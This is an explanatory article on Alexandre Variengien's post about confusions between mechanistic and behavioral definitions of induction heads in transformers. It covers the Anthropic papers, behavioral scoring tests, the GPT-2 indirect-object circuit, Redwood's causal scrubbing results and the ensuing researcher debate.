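# Alexandre Variengien on common confusions about induction heads

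## What is an induction head, and why does it have two definitions?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Dursley" and the text reaches "Durs" again, an induction head raises the probability that "ley" comes next. Two papers from the AI company Anthropic gave the term its meaning. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found induction heads in a toy model and explained how they work. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for them in much larger models and defined them by how they behave on a test text. In *some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien (2023) named the two kinds mechanistic and behavioral induction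 heads.

Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work back from a network's learned weights to an algorithm that a person can follow. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one such algorithm, though Neel Nanda, who worked on both papers, calls the term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

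### What an attention head does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Dursley" is rare enough to be split into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss is the penalty for a bad prediction, and it is higher when the model gave less probability to the actual next token.

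Inside the model, each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as an encoding of the token there. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads running in parallel.

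A head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at every position up to and including the current one. It multiplies the query with each key to get an attention score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then sums the values using those weights and writes the result into the current position. So the query and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues noticed that these two jobs depend on separate sets of learned weights, which one can study in isolation. They called the first set the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit.

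### How two heads continue a pattern

The usual shorthand for induction is [A][B] … [A] → [B], which means that when token A appears again, the model predicts B, the token that followed A earlier. In the Dursley case, A is "urs" and B is "ley". A head at the second "urs" has to attend to the first "ley".

A first-layer head can't do this, because the key at "ley" depends only on the token "ley" and perhaps its position, not on the "urs" before it. One-layer models do copy, but crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads copy a lot. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that tend to follow the current token in text generally. It can't use what followed the current token last time, which is the information needed to predict an invented surname.

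With two layers, a pair of heads can do the job:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about the token there. The vector at the first "ley" now also records that "urs" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" computes its query from the token "urs".
3. The induction head computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at the first "ley" therefore encodes "urs" and matches the query, so the attention goes there. K-composition is the name for this arrangement, in which a later head builds its keys out of an earlier head's output.
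4. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the token it has found, raising the logit of "ley".

If "urs" has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing. The mechanism works the same way for any tokens A and B, so the pair of heads applies a general rule and doesn't need a stored table of word pairs.

Elhage and colleagues write the crucial piece of the QK circuit as Id ⊗ A(prev) ⊗ W. The first slot describes how information moves between positions on the query side, and Id (the identity) means that it stays put. The second slot does the same for the key side, where A(prev) is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, shifting everything one place forward. W is the rule for comparing the two. Multiplied out, the attention score from position i to position j is

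score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁

where tᵢ is a vector with a 1 in the slot for the token at position i and 0 everywhere else. All the formula does is look up one entry in a giant table, in the row for the current token and the column for the token *before* position j. For induction the table needs large entries on its diagonal, where row and column are the same token. Suppose W were simply 10 times the identity matrix. The first "ley" would score 10 and every other position 0, and in a text of a hundred tokens softmax would send over 99% of the attention to "ley".

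A real W is far messier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarize it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of W is a combination of tokens that W maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens on the query side matches the same group on the key side. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so it is a good sign that the head matches like with like if nearly all of W's eigenvalues are positive. The same test on the OV circuit picks out heads that copy. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so they describe the average token, and Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can pass the test while some tokens still lower their own logits.

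### The evidence from one small model

All of this comes from reverse engineering a single two-layer model with no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues gave it a string of random tokens repeated three times, and its induction heads attended to the tokens that the theory predicts. They also plotted every head by how positive its QK and OV eigenvalues were, and all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive. This second test doesn't seem circular, even though the researchers first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, because, as they argue, a strong connection could just as well have had mixed or negative eigenvalues.

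The paper's diagram of how the heads connect was misleading as first published. The only substantial composition it showed was K-composition with one previous-token head. Chris Olah, one of the authors, later reported a bug. To save computation, the team's code reordered a product of matrices in a way that preserves eigenvalues but changes the norm they meant to measure. The code instead measured how far an induction head builds its query from the same subspace that the previous-token head writes into. An induction head should do this, so the faulty measure was high for induction and filtered out most other composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The text had always described the two-head circuit as "the minimal way to create an induction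 head", and the correction is a reason to take "minimal" literally, since an induction head can also rely on other heads.

### Why the second paper switched to behavior

Olsson and colleagues wanted to make a claim about large models, where the weight analysis does not apply. In a model made only of attention layers, one can multiply the weight matrices along any path to see what the path does. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function in the middle, which prevents this. Olsson and colleagues also admit that the first paper was "a bit vague on the exact definition" and used the label for a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They therefore defined induction heads by behavior alone, and treated agreement with the 2021 mechanism as a separate claim to show in small models.

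Different mechanisms can produce even plain copying. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of one that doesn't use a previous-token head. Instead, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its *position*, and the induction head adjusts its query to point one place further along.

Under the new definition, an induction head is any head that does both prefix matching and copying on a random sequence of tokens that is then repeated. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that came right after the previous occurrence of the current token. (The paper's wording has had this backwards since a correction in September 2022, but its gloss, "the token which induction would suggest comes next", is right.) Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

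Each property has a score. For prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front. The score is the average attention the head gives to the tokens induction would pick. For example, in the text "lamp seven moss lamp seven moss", the head should attend from the second "lamp" to the first "seven", from the second "seven" to the first "moss", and from the second "moss" to the second "lamp", which followed the first "moss". If it puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention on those targets, its prefix-matching score is the mean, 0.8.

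To measure copying, they take 25 distinct random tokens, convert the head's output directly into changes in the logits, subtract the mean and set negative changes to zero. They then compare the boost to the attended token with the boost to all the tokens in the sample, on a scale from −1 to 1. A head that attends to "seven" scores 1 if it raises only the logit for "seven", and −1 if it raises only those for "lamp" and "moss". A head in layer 21 of Anthropic's 40-layer model, which copies literal text, scored 0.89 for copying and 0.75 for prefix matching. The scores form a continuum, and the definition sets no exact cutoff.

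The random tokens rule out the crude copying that one-layer models do. In ordinary prose, a head can attend to the right token just because that token often follows the current one. Random text has no such regularities, so a head needs induction to attend to the right token.

In the small attention-only models, the new scores agree well with the old weight-based measures. Copying scores track the OV eigenvalues, and prefix-matching scores track the eigenvalues of W. This check connects the two definitions, but it covers only models simple enough for the weight analysis. The behavioral test works on any model whose activations one can read. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied it to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate heads, mostly from the middle layers onward.

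### The claim about in-context learning

Induction heads drew so much interest because Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that they could be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to predict better, and there are two common ways to measure it. Many people think of few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gets the next example of a task right after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

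The token-loss difference is more general and needs no choice of task, but it is oddly constant. It stays near 0.4 nats (the model gives the right token roughly one and a half times as much probability, in a geometric average) for models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters. The larger models predict better throughout, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A quantity that varies so little with model size probably doesn't measure what most people mean by few-shot ability.

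Literal copying could hardly explain most in-context learning in a large model, so the hypothesis also needs a fuzzy version of the rule, in which A and B only have to resemble the earlier pair, as a word resembles its translation. In the original web edition of the paper, Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet prove mechanistically that induction heads do this in general, and they offer examples from the 13-billion-parameter model instead.

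The rest of the evidence comes from following 34 models through training. Early on, in a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the loss difference jumps from under 0.15 nats to its final level, and induction heads form in the same window. Neither change occurs in one-layer models. To go beyond correlation, the researchers altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the key at the position before. This provides the shift that normally requires a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner.

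The most direct evidence comes from ablation, which here means deleting one head's output and measuring what the model loses. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference turned out to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by model size:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
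| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The middle column is one grade lower because deleting a head can also disturb the MLP layers that read from it, which makes the measurement harder to interpret. The right-hand column has no causal entry because the researchers didn't run ablations on the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads to test, and each test takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than model size. The researchers also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model over training, against 200 for each small one, so two curves jumping at the same time is weaker evidence in the large models.

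Olsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival explanation that the jump may mark the moment when a model first learns to chain heads across layers. Induction heads would appear then, along with any other mechanism that needs chaining. A large model has room for many more of these other mechanisms than a small one, and together they could account for more of the improvement than the induction heads do.

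## What did Variengien's post correct, and who had made the mistake?

Variengien published *some common confusion about induction heads* on the forum LessWrong on 28 March 2023, a year after the second Anthropic paper. The post contains no new experiments. Variengien offered it as opinion, informed by six months of research at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, and by conversations with other researchers. Many of those researchers believed that someone had already worked out how induction heads operate in large language models. Variengien thought this was false, and that they believed it because the term "induction head" had two definitions.

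### The two-head mechanism is only the minimal one

The simplest way to build induction is with a previous-token head and an induction head, but a model can use something more elaborate. If a text contains "She opened the letter and closed the door", and later "She opened the", a head that matches only the current token, "the", finds two earlier cases, followed by "letter" and "door", and the match doesn't favor either. A head that also matches the token before, "opened", can pick "letter", but it needs information from two positions back as well as one. Elhage and colleagues had seen other two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose.

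Variengien therefore reserves "mechanistic induction head" for the strict two-head version, although the 2021 paper used "induction head" more broadly. In ordinary text, a token often has several earlier matches, because words like "the" recur constantly. Saanum (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, some induction heads attend more to the token after the latest match and others to the token after the first. Some heads' attention also depended on what came before the match.

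Variengien didn't claim to know how much the simple mechanism leaves out, even in the toy model. The post leaves open whether the 2021 account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

### An argument that changes its subject

The post's main target is a line of reasoning that introductions to the topic tend to squeeze into a paragraph. Spelled out, it goes like this:

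1. Induction heads work by the two-head mechanism.
2. Large models contain many induction heads.
3. Induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large models.
4. So the two-head mechanism may account for most in-context learning in large models.

This argument uses "induction heads" in two senses. Premise 1 is about mechanistic induction heads, since the evidence for it is the weights of a toy model. Premises 2 and 3 are about behavioral induction heads, since researchers picked out those heads by their scores on repeated random tokens. The conclusion therefore follows only with a further premise, that the behavioral induction heads of large models are also mechanistic ones.

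The two-head definition supports only the converse of that premise. Variengien notes that a mechanistic induction head is also a behavioral one, because a head that looks up the right token and copies it will do so on random text as well. But a head need not be mechanistic to pass the random-token test. The position-based heads in GPT-2, for example, would pass it without any previous-token head. Since the two-head account is already incomplete for a two-layer model, Variengien finds it "overly optimistic" to explain a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model from its activations on random tokens.

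Premise 3 has a separate weakness, which clearer terms wouldn't cure: for large models, the word "most" rests on correlations alone.

### Heads that score alike and do different work

Even leaving the mechanism aside, Variengien argues that a high score shows little about what a head does. In random text, repetition is the only pattern a head can use. Variengien suspects that some heads process context in complicated ways on ordinary prose and fall back to induction when nothing else is available.

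One of the post's examples comes from the 40-layer model that Olsson and colleagues studied. Given the same passage in English, French and German, a head in layer 7 attends to the word in an earlier version that means the same as the next word. Its attention jumps around where the languages order their words differently. On random tokens, this translation head has a prefix-matching score of 0.85, higher than the 0.75 of a head that copies literal text. A third head, which matches abstract patterns, scores 0.94. On a line with "January bird", it attends mostly to an earlier line with "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and skips "grey bird". The three prefix-matching scores alone don't show which head translates.

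The translation head's copying score is only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal copier and 0.69 for the pattern matcher. Olsson and colleagues nonetheless describe all three as scoring highly on both tests. They guess that later layers process the translation head's output further, which would explain why it often fails to raise the logit of the right word directly. The head therefore barely meets the copying half of the behavioral definition, though it clearly meets the other half. A more recent paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, treats heads that copy tokens and heads that copy word meanings as separate types.

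The fact that a translation head copies random tokens fits two explanations. Olsson and colleagues suggest that copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as translating English into English is copying. On that view, the random-token test detects a simple instance of what the head always does. If Variengien's suspicion is right, the test may instead detect something the head rarely does in prose.

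Variengien had helped to find a cleaner case. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which heads GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, the task of naming the recipient at the end of a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for instance, the model should predict "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number within the layer, so 5.5 is head 5 of layer 5 (counting from zero). Simplified, the circuit runs as follows:

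1. At the second "John", heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token that followed the first "John". This is the induction pattern, and Wang and colleagues call them Induction Heads. Other heads attend to the first "John" itself.
2. At the final "to", four later heads attend to the second "John" and pick up the information that the earlier heads left there. They use it to steer the next group of heads away from "John".
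3. Heads 9.6 and 9.9, along with a third, then attend from the final "to" to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it. These are the Name Movers.

Variengien cites the charts in that paper to say that heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 are all in the top 10% of the model's heads for both prefix matching and copying on random tokens. All four are induction heads by the behavioral definition.

But 9.6 and 9.9 don't do induction in the example sentence. The token "to" appears earlier, in "went to the store", so an induction head at the final "to" should attend to "the" and predict it. The Name Movers instead give an average of 59% of their attention to the recipient's name across the test sentences. Variengien later tested head 9.9 in *Input swap graphs* (2023) by giving it the input from one sentence while the rest of the model processed another. The model's predictions barely changed as long as both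 sentences had the same recipient. Some sentences that mention a bone were exceptions that Variengien could not fully explain.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do attend where induction heads should, but the word an induction head would then predict, "went", is no use for this task. The later heads use the output of 5.5 and 6.9 to locate the first "John". To test this, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of these two heads, and of the heads that attend to the first "John", and replaced them with the same heads' outputs on other sentences. When the replacement carried the wrong position, performance fell at least 88% as much as when the researchers interfered with the four steering heads directly. When it carried different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large.

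Two things limit what this example can prove. First, the top 10% of 144 heads is about 14 heads, and a head's rank doesn't show how high its score is. (Wang and colleagues place 5.5 and 6.9 only among the top 20 heads for copying.) Second, a head can do two jobs at once. Head 5.5 may well raise the logit of "went" at the second "John" while also leaving a pointer for later heads, and the experiments on the circuit don't rule this out. The Name Movers are stronger evidence, because at the final "to" they attend somewhere that induction would not. But the test sentences came from only 15 templates, so Variengien's objection to judging heads on narrow data also applies to the label "Name Mover".

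Variengien still finds the random-token scores useful for spotting heads that may process context. A high score is a reason to start investigating a head, and he warns against treating it as the result of that investigation.

### Who overclaimed?

In a footnote, Variengien says the two Anthropic papers did not make this error. Explaining a large model's heads from the toy mechanism is "not what the papers claim", and the post deliberately sets up a sharp tension.

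This is mostly right for Olsson and colleagues. They switch definitions openly, and they write that fully reverse engineering the more complex heads "is beyond us". Still, they made the two definitions easy to confuse. The subsection that defines induction heads by behavior opens by describing them as a circuit of two heads in different layers. Their central hypothesis, offered as a conjecture, is that circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" carry out most in-context learning in large models. This is the premise missing from the argument above.

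They also list some of their evidence on large models as "mechanistic", but the word is ambiguous there. The argument starts from how the heads behave. If a head searches for earlier cases and copies what came next, it must improve some predictions. That is a good reason to think induction heads contribute *something* in large models, but the argument would hold whatever mechanism made the heads behave this way.

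Elhage and colleagues went further near the end of the 2021 paper, where they preview the next one. They say that large models form many induction heads, whose "basic building block" is K-composition with a previous-token head, "just as we saw here", and that this appears to be a central driver of in-context learning in models of all sizes. They present the missing premise as a finding, but the 2022 paper didn't establish it for large models, so Variengien is too generous on this point in the footnote.

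The claim could still be true, and some evidence outside the toy setting supports it. Wang and colleagues searched for earlier heads that influence the keys of GPT-2 small's Induction Heads. The two that mattered most, 2.2 and 4.11, both attend mainly to the previous token. They also looked for heads that act through the query, as the position-based mechanism would require, and found no significant effect. GPT-2 small has MLP layers, so this is K-composition in a normal transformer, though only for a few heads on one task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyze the weights as thoroughly as the 2021 paper did.

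The same paper also contains a small instance of the confusion. Wang and colleagues wrote that they ran the prefix-matching and copying tests "to test the induction mechanism", but those tests measure behavior. Their search for previous-token heads was what tested the mechanism. Variengien co-wrote the paper and published the correction less than five months later.

The post links to an illustrated walkthrough, *Induction heads*, as one introduction to the topic. The walkthrough's author calls induction heads "a well-studied and understood circuit in transformers". A few lines later, the author writes that they are "present even in large models" and that some evidence suggests they might be the mechanism for most in-context learning there. Each statement has a basis in one of the Anthropic papers, and the author hedges the last one in wording that closely follows Olsson and colleagues. But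 the circuit that researchers understood was in a toy model, while the heads in large models had only passed a behavioral test. The author never concludes that the heads in large models are known to work by the same circuit, but a newcomer could easily do so because the introduction doesn't explain this difference in evidence.

The fault lies mainly with summaries that conflated the two papers, though the 2021 paper contributed to the confusion. It is hard to say how many people were confused, because the evidence is a couple of researchers' recollections of conversations.

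### Earlier warnings and first responses

One of those researchers was Lawrence Chan, who had drawn the same distinction and announced Variengien's forthcoming post in an earlier post on definitions in AI safety. Chan argued that a behavioral definition is easy to check and works even for people who are wrong about the causes. For example, people could recognize fire even when they believed it released a substance called phlogiston. A mechanistic definition is harder to check, but a correct one predicts more, such as what will happen on new kinds of text or after an ablation. This helps explain why the confusion is so tempting, since merging the two definitions of an induction head seems to offer both the easy test and the predictive power.

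Chan defined a mechanistic induction head slightly differently, as a head that implements copying through composition on either the key or the query side. That would include the position-based heads in GPT-2, which Variengien's strict two-head definition leaves out. Neel Nanda's glossary had already made a different distinction, using "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for the behavior.

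Variengien thanked Chan, Nanda, Chris Olah, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt for feedback on drafts. Olah and Nanda had worked on both Anthropic papers, so people who knew the original research well had seen the criticism before it appeared, though they may not have agreed with all of it.

In a comment, Aryaman Arora wrote that the point about random tokens made induction heads feel much less coherent as a class. Arora also asked whether some heads might do something like induction on natural text but stay inactive on random tokens, which are so unlike the training data. The test would then make the opposite error and miss a head it should find. This is plausible, since Olsson and colleagues allow that some induction heads may specialize in certain kinds of tokens. A head that used the two-head mechanism only for surnames would score low on a random sample, because the sample would contain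 few surnames. Variengien's rule that every mechanistic induction head is also a behavioral one would then have exceptions.

Variengien had no confident answer, but described a related result from REMIX, an interpretability research program at Redwood. Researchers there measured how much each head in GPT-2 small depends on distant context. For each head, they replaced the distant part of its input with text from a random other document and recorded how much the model's in-context loss rose. Some heads were sensitive to this change even though they scored low on the induction tests.

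These heads depend heavily on context but are not behavioral induction heads, so the induction scores can't detect all context processing. Variengien couldn't say whether the heads do a kind of induction that only natural text brings out or something else. The comment is preliminary evidence, since it gives neither the number of such heads nor the size of the effect.

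## How much of an induction head's work does the two-head mechanism explain?

Variengien remarks that the two-head account is incomplete even for a two-layer model, based on an experiment Redwood Research published in 2022. Redwood turned the account into a precise hypothesis and tested it on a small attention-only model. The hypothesis recovered 35% of what the induction heads contribute to the model's predictions. Several additions to the hypothesis raised the score to around 90%. People who know the result well still disagree about what the 35% means.

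### How causal scrubbing scores an explanation

The method is causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, present as a way to measure how well an explanation accounts for a model's behavior. An explanation of a circuit lists what matters, which implies that everything else doesn't. Causal scrubbing takes the implication literally. It replaces everything the explanation leaves out with activations from other text and measures how much worse the model predicts. For induction heads, the procedure was roughly this:

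1. Take a text whose next token is known, and pair it with a second, unrelated text.
2. Split the model's computation into separate paths, so that each path can receive either text. As long as every path receives the first text, the output is exactly the same as before.
3. Send the first text down the paths that the explanation says matter, and the second text down all the others.
4. Measure the loss on the first text's next token, and average over many pairs.

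The full method also allows swapping activations between texts that the explanation treats as equivalent. In an example from Nanda (2024), *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, an activation should encode only that the previous token is "cat", so it can be replaced with the same activation from any other text where the previous token is "cat".

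A score needs two reference points. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers gave the induction heads only the unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what these heads contribute, and every explanation gets a score for how much of it survives:

loss recovered = (0.213 − scrubbed loss) / 0.053

A score of 35% therefore corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, which is closer to the loss of the model without working induction heads than to that of the intact model.

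The model had two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. The researchers used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. They then measured the loss only after tokens selected to favor induction. To select these tokens, they compared two crude predictors on a large sample of web text. The first used only how often each token follows each other token in general. The second started from the same frequencies, but when predicting whether B would follow the current token A, it raised B's probability for each earlier A followed by B and lowered it for each earlier A followed by something else. The researchers selected a token if the second predictor did better after it on average. They didn't check whether induction worked in any particular passage, so the sample includes cases where it fails. Even so, the 35% comes from a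 sample that favors induction, and they report that explanations recover less of the loss when the test covers all tokens.

### Where the simple mechanism falls short

Under the two-head mechanism, the induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on what the previous-token head copied from one place back, and its value only on the token at the attended position. Restricting only the query in this way recovered 51%, only the key 79%, and only the value 90%. Restricting all three at once gave the 35%.

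Multiplying the three separate scores gives 36%, almost exactly the combined result. The product is also within two percentage points of the combined score for every later version of the explanation. So the compounding of three partly correct claims is enough to explain the low total, without any special interaction between the three inputs.

The query turned out to be the weakest part, which is surprising because it is the simplest part of the standard account. At the second "urs", the head's query should only need to contain the current token. But first-layer heads often attend partly to their own position, and so add a transformed copy of "urs" to the vector there. The induction head's weights develop with this copy present and probably rely on it. The scrubbed query combined the right token with first-layer output from an unrelated text, so the head received misleading information as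 well as too little.

The researchers changed the explanation step by step:

| What may feed the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head mechanism only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention weights from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three positions for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
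| The same, with four first-layer heads fully intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified for queries, none intact for keys | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with two kinds of attention for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The figure reaches 62% when the transformed copies are included. All first-layer heads may now contribute, but their attention weights come from the unrelated text, so the induction heads can only use what those heads do regardless of context.

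The change that raises the figure to 76% lets the head match longer prefixes, such as "D" and "urs" together instead of "urs" alone. The researchers tried several sets of positions, and the current token plus the two before it was the smallest set that captured nearly all of the gain. The gain may not come entirely from prefix matching, because the wider window also lets the key at "ley" depend on "ley" itself, so the head could favor copying some tokens over others.

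To reach 91%, the researchers stopped scrubbing four first-layer heads when computing queries and keys. One was the previous-token head, and the other three mostly attend to copies of the current token. In a passage about American politics, one of these three attended from the last "Democratic" to every "Democratic" in the text. They were unhappy with this version despite its score, because it left four heads intact without explaining much about what those heads do.

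They then made the explanation more specific again. A first-layer head that attends to other copies of "Democratic" reads the same token vector from each of them, so its output should be about the same as if it attended only to its own position. Replacing the three heads with this simpler behavior for the queries lowered the score for the queries only from 98% to 97%. The overall score fell to 86%, mostly because they were again scrubbing the previous-token head for the keys.

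That head doesn't always attend to the previous token. At "ve" in "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". After "a" or "an" it tends to look two places back, and at a period it often attends more to the period itself. The researchers used a few such rules to sort positions into typical and atypical ones, and drew attention weights only from positions of the same kind. This recovered three more points, bringing the total to 89%. They call this two-way split "clearly somewhat wrong" because it treats all atypical positions alike.

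### Why another test gave 65%

Adam Scherlis, also at Redwood, had already tested the same idea differently, and Olsson and colleagues published the results alongside their paper. In small two-layer models, Scherlis replaced a head's attention scores with idealized ones and compared the increase in loss with the increase from ablating the head. Making the previous-token head attend to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, Scherlis used a pattern that attends to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches. This recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two-token prefixes recovered another 10%.

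These figures, though far better than 35%, measure something different. Scherlis supplied the head with the right place to attend and left its values alone, so the 65% measures how well strict induction describes where the head attends, however the head computes it. The scrubbing test evaluates the mechanism, because the two induction heads had to compute where to attend from restricted inputs, and their values were restricted too. In Variengien's terms, Scherlis's figure is closer to a score for the behavioral definition, although Scherlis also reports, based on the weights, that K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the QK circuit.

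The 99% also suggests that some of the missing 65% in Redwood's test comes from how the researchers scrubbed. Scherlis gave the previous-token head a perfect pattern, with no exceptions. Redwood's researchers gave it a pattern from an unrelated text, including that text's exceptions. If the unrelated text had "an" just before the position that corresponds to "ley", the head would look two places back from that position instead of one, and the induction head would lose the key it needs. The two projects may not have used the same model, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but the borrowed exceptions make the two-head mechanism look somewhat worse than it is.

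### A mechanism the test could not have found

A head could also attend in the ideal way without the two-head mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a position-based route called pointer arithmetic. Suppose "urs" is at position 40, "ley" is at position 41, and "urs" appears again at position 200. An earlier head fetches position 40, and the induction head turns it into a query for position 41. The key at 41 only has to encode its own position, so "ley" needs no record of the token before it.

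Such a head could do very well on Scherlis's test, but it should do very badly if one restricted its query to the current token, because it receives the pointer through its query.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that pointer arithmetic requires positional embeddings, vectors that encode a token's position. GPT-2 adds them to each token's vector at the start, so any head can copy them. Redwood's test model added position information to queries and keys but not to values, so a first-layer head could not directly pass a position on. Pointer arithmetic therefore had little role in the model where the two-head mechanism scored 35%. The score could be lower in a model that allows both mechanisms, though the key-side evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that at least two heads in GPT-2 small rely on previous-token heads.

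### What the percentage can hide

Loss recovered can exceed 100% if scrubbing happens to help the model, and it can be negative if scrubbing does more damage than removing the heads' information altogether. So the 35% figure is not really the share of an induction head's work that researchers understand.

An empty explanation can get a high score. For example, the claim that everything matters scores 100% because it leaves nothing to scrub. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* says that more specific explanations are better, other things being equal, but leaves open how to define "specific". Choosing between the 91% and 86% versions above is therefore a judgment call, and Redwood's researchers chose the 86% version.

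Averaging the loss can also hide a false explanation. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples that recover the full loss because scrubbing makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others. If the loss on two texts goes from 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.3, the average is unchanged and the explanation passes. Looking at the loss on each text would expose this. The post also warns that the method can't distinguish between two explanations that give the same outputs for the same inputs. A commenter replied that this depends on how detailed the explanations are, and that the test should catch an explanation that specifies the intermediate steps of one sorting algorithm when the model uses another.

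The choice of baseline matters too. Redwood also tested an explanation of a model that judges whether parentheses balance. The explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, while a model that ignores its input and always gives the overall frequency of balanced strings would have scored 0.573. A reader couldn't tell from the 72% figure that the scrubbed model predicted worse than a constant. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, because a very confident model incurs a large loss for each mistake.

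Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later admitted to having been "pretty wrong" about what "loss explained" was. Shlegeris compared it to the loss that developers minimize when they train a language model. Minimizing loss on web text produces models that write well, and people then judge the models by their writing rather than by their loss. Researchers could likewise use loss explained to search for explanations, then judge those explanations by whether they help with some further task.

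### Is it mostly true, or a small part of the story?

Variengien is undecided between these two readings but sees merit in the two-head mechanism as a summary, and expects the two-head circuit to recover more loss than any other choice of paths if an explanation may use only one path for each of the query, key and value.

Chris Olah defended a stronger position in a forum exchange with Shlegeris, who had suggested that the 2021 paper described only what certain heads do on certain text, and that those heads also do an unknown amount of something else. (Shlegeris cited Lawrence Chan's post on definitions, not Variengien's.) Olah replied that most induction heads are "at least primarily induction heads", and that the scrubbing results had little bearing on this. Suppose someone calls a neuron a golden retriever detector, and it turns out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds. The description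 was wrong, but the neuron still has one function. On this view, Redwood had refined the description of induction without showing that the heads do unrelated things. Shlegeris conceded that the results were probably about a different question.

Olah was right about that. Most of Redwood's additions, such as longer prefixes and transformed copies of the current token, are better ways to find the earlier match. None of the additions requires the heads to do anything besides induction. But the test also gives little evidence that the heads do only induction, because the researchers selected tokens where induction helps. Olah's own evidence came from informally looking at how such heads behave on many random passages.

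The argument resumed in December 2023 in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023). Nanda offered induction heads as a sign that models have structure people can understand. Shlegeris answered that there are no induction heads, in the sense of heads "well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction", and guessed that the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation.

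Nanda found 1% "crazy low" and asked for a measurement of how much of the loss a short program that does strict induction would recover if it replaced the heads, compared with replacing their output by its average. Shlegeris said the program would do far better than 1%, perhaps 10–20%. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the method's creators, thought this about right given the causal scrubbing results. Greenblatt also doubted that the figure could be as low as 1% in small attention-only models, though it might be in big ones. Greenblatt brought Variengien's post into the discussion, linking it as relevant context next to Redwood's results.

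The 10–20% figure is lower than both published results, 35% from scrubbing and Scherlis's 65% for attention alone. Scoring all tokens would lower the 35%, but Redwood's write-up doesn't include the size of the drop, so 10–20% is best treated as an informed guess. The 1% figure was not based on a measurement.

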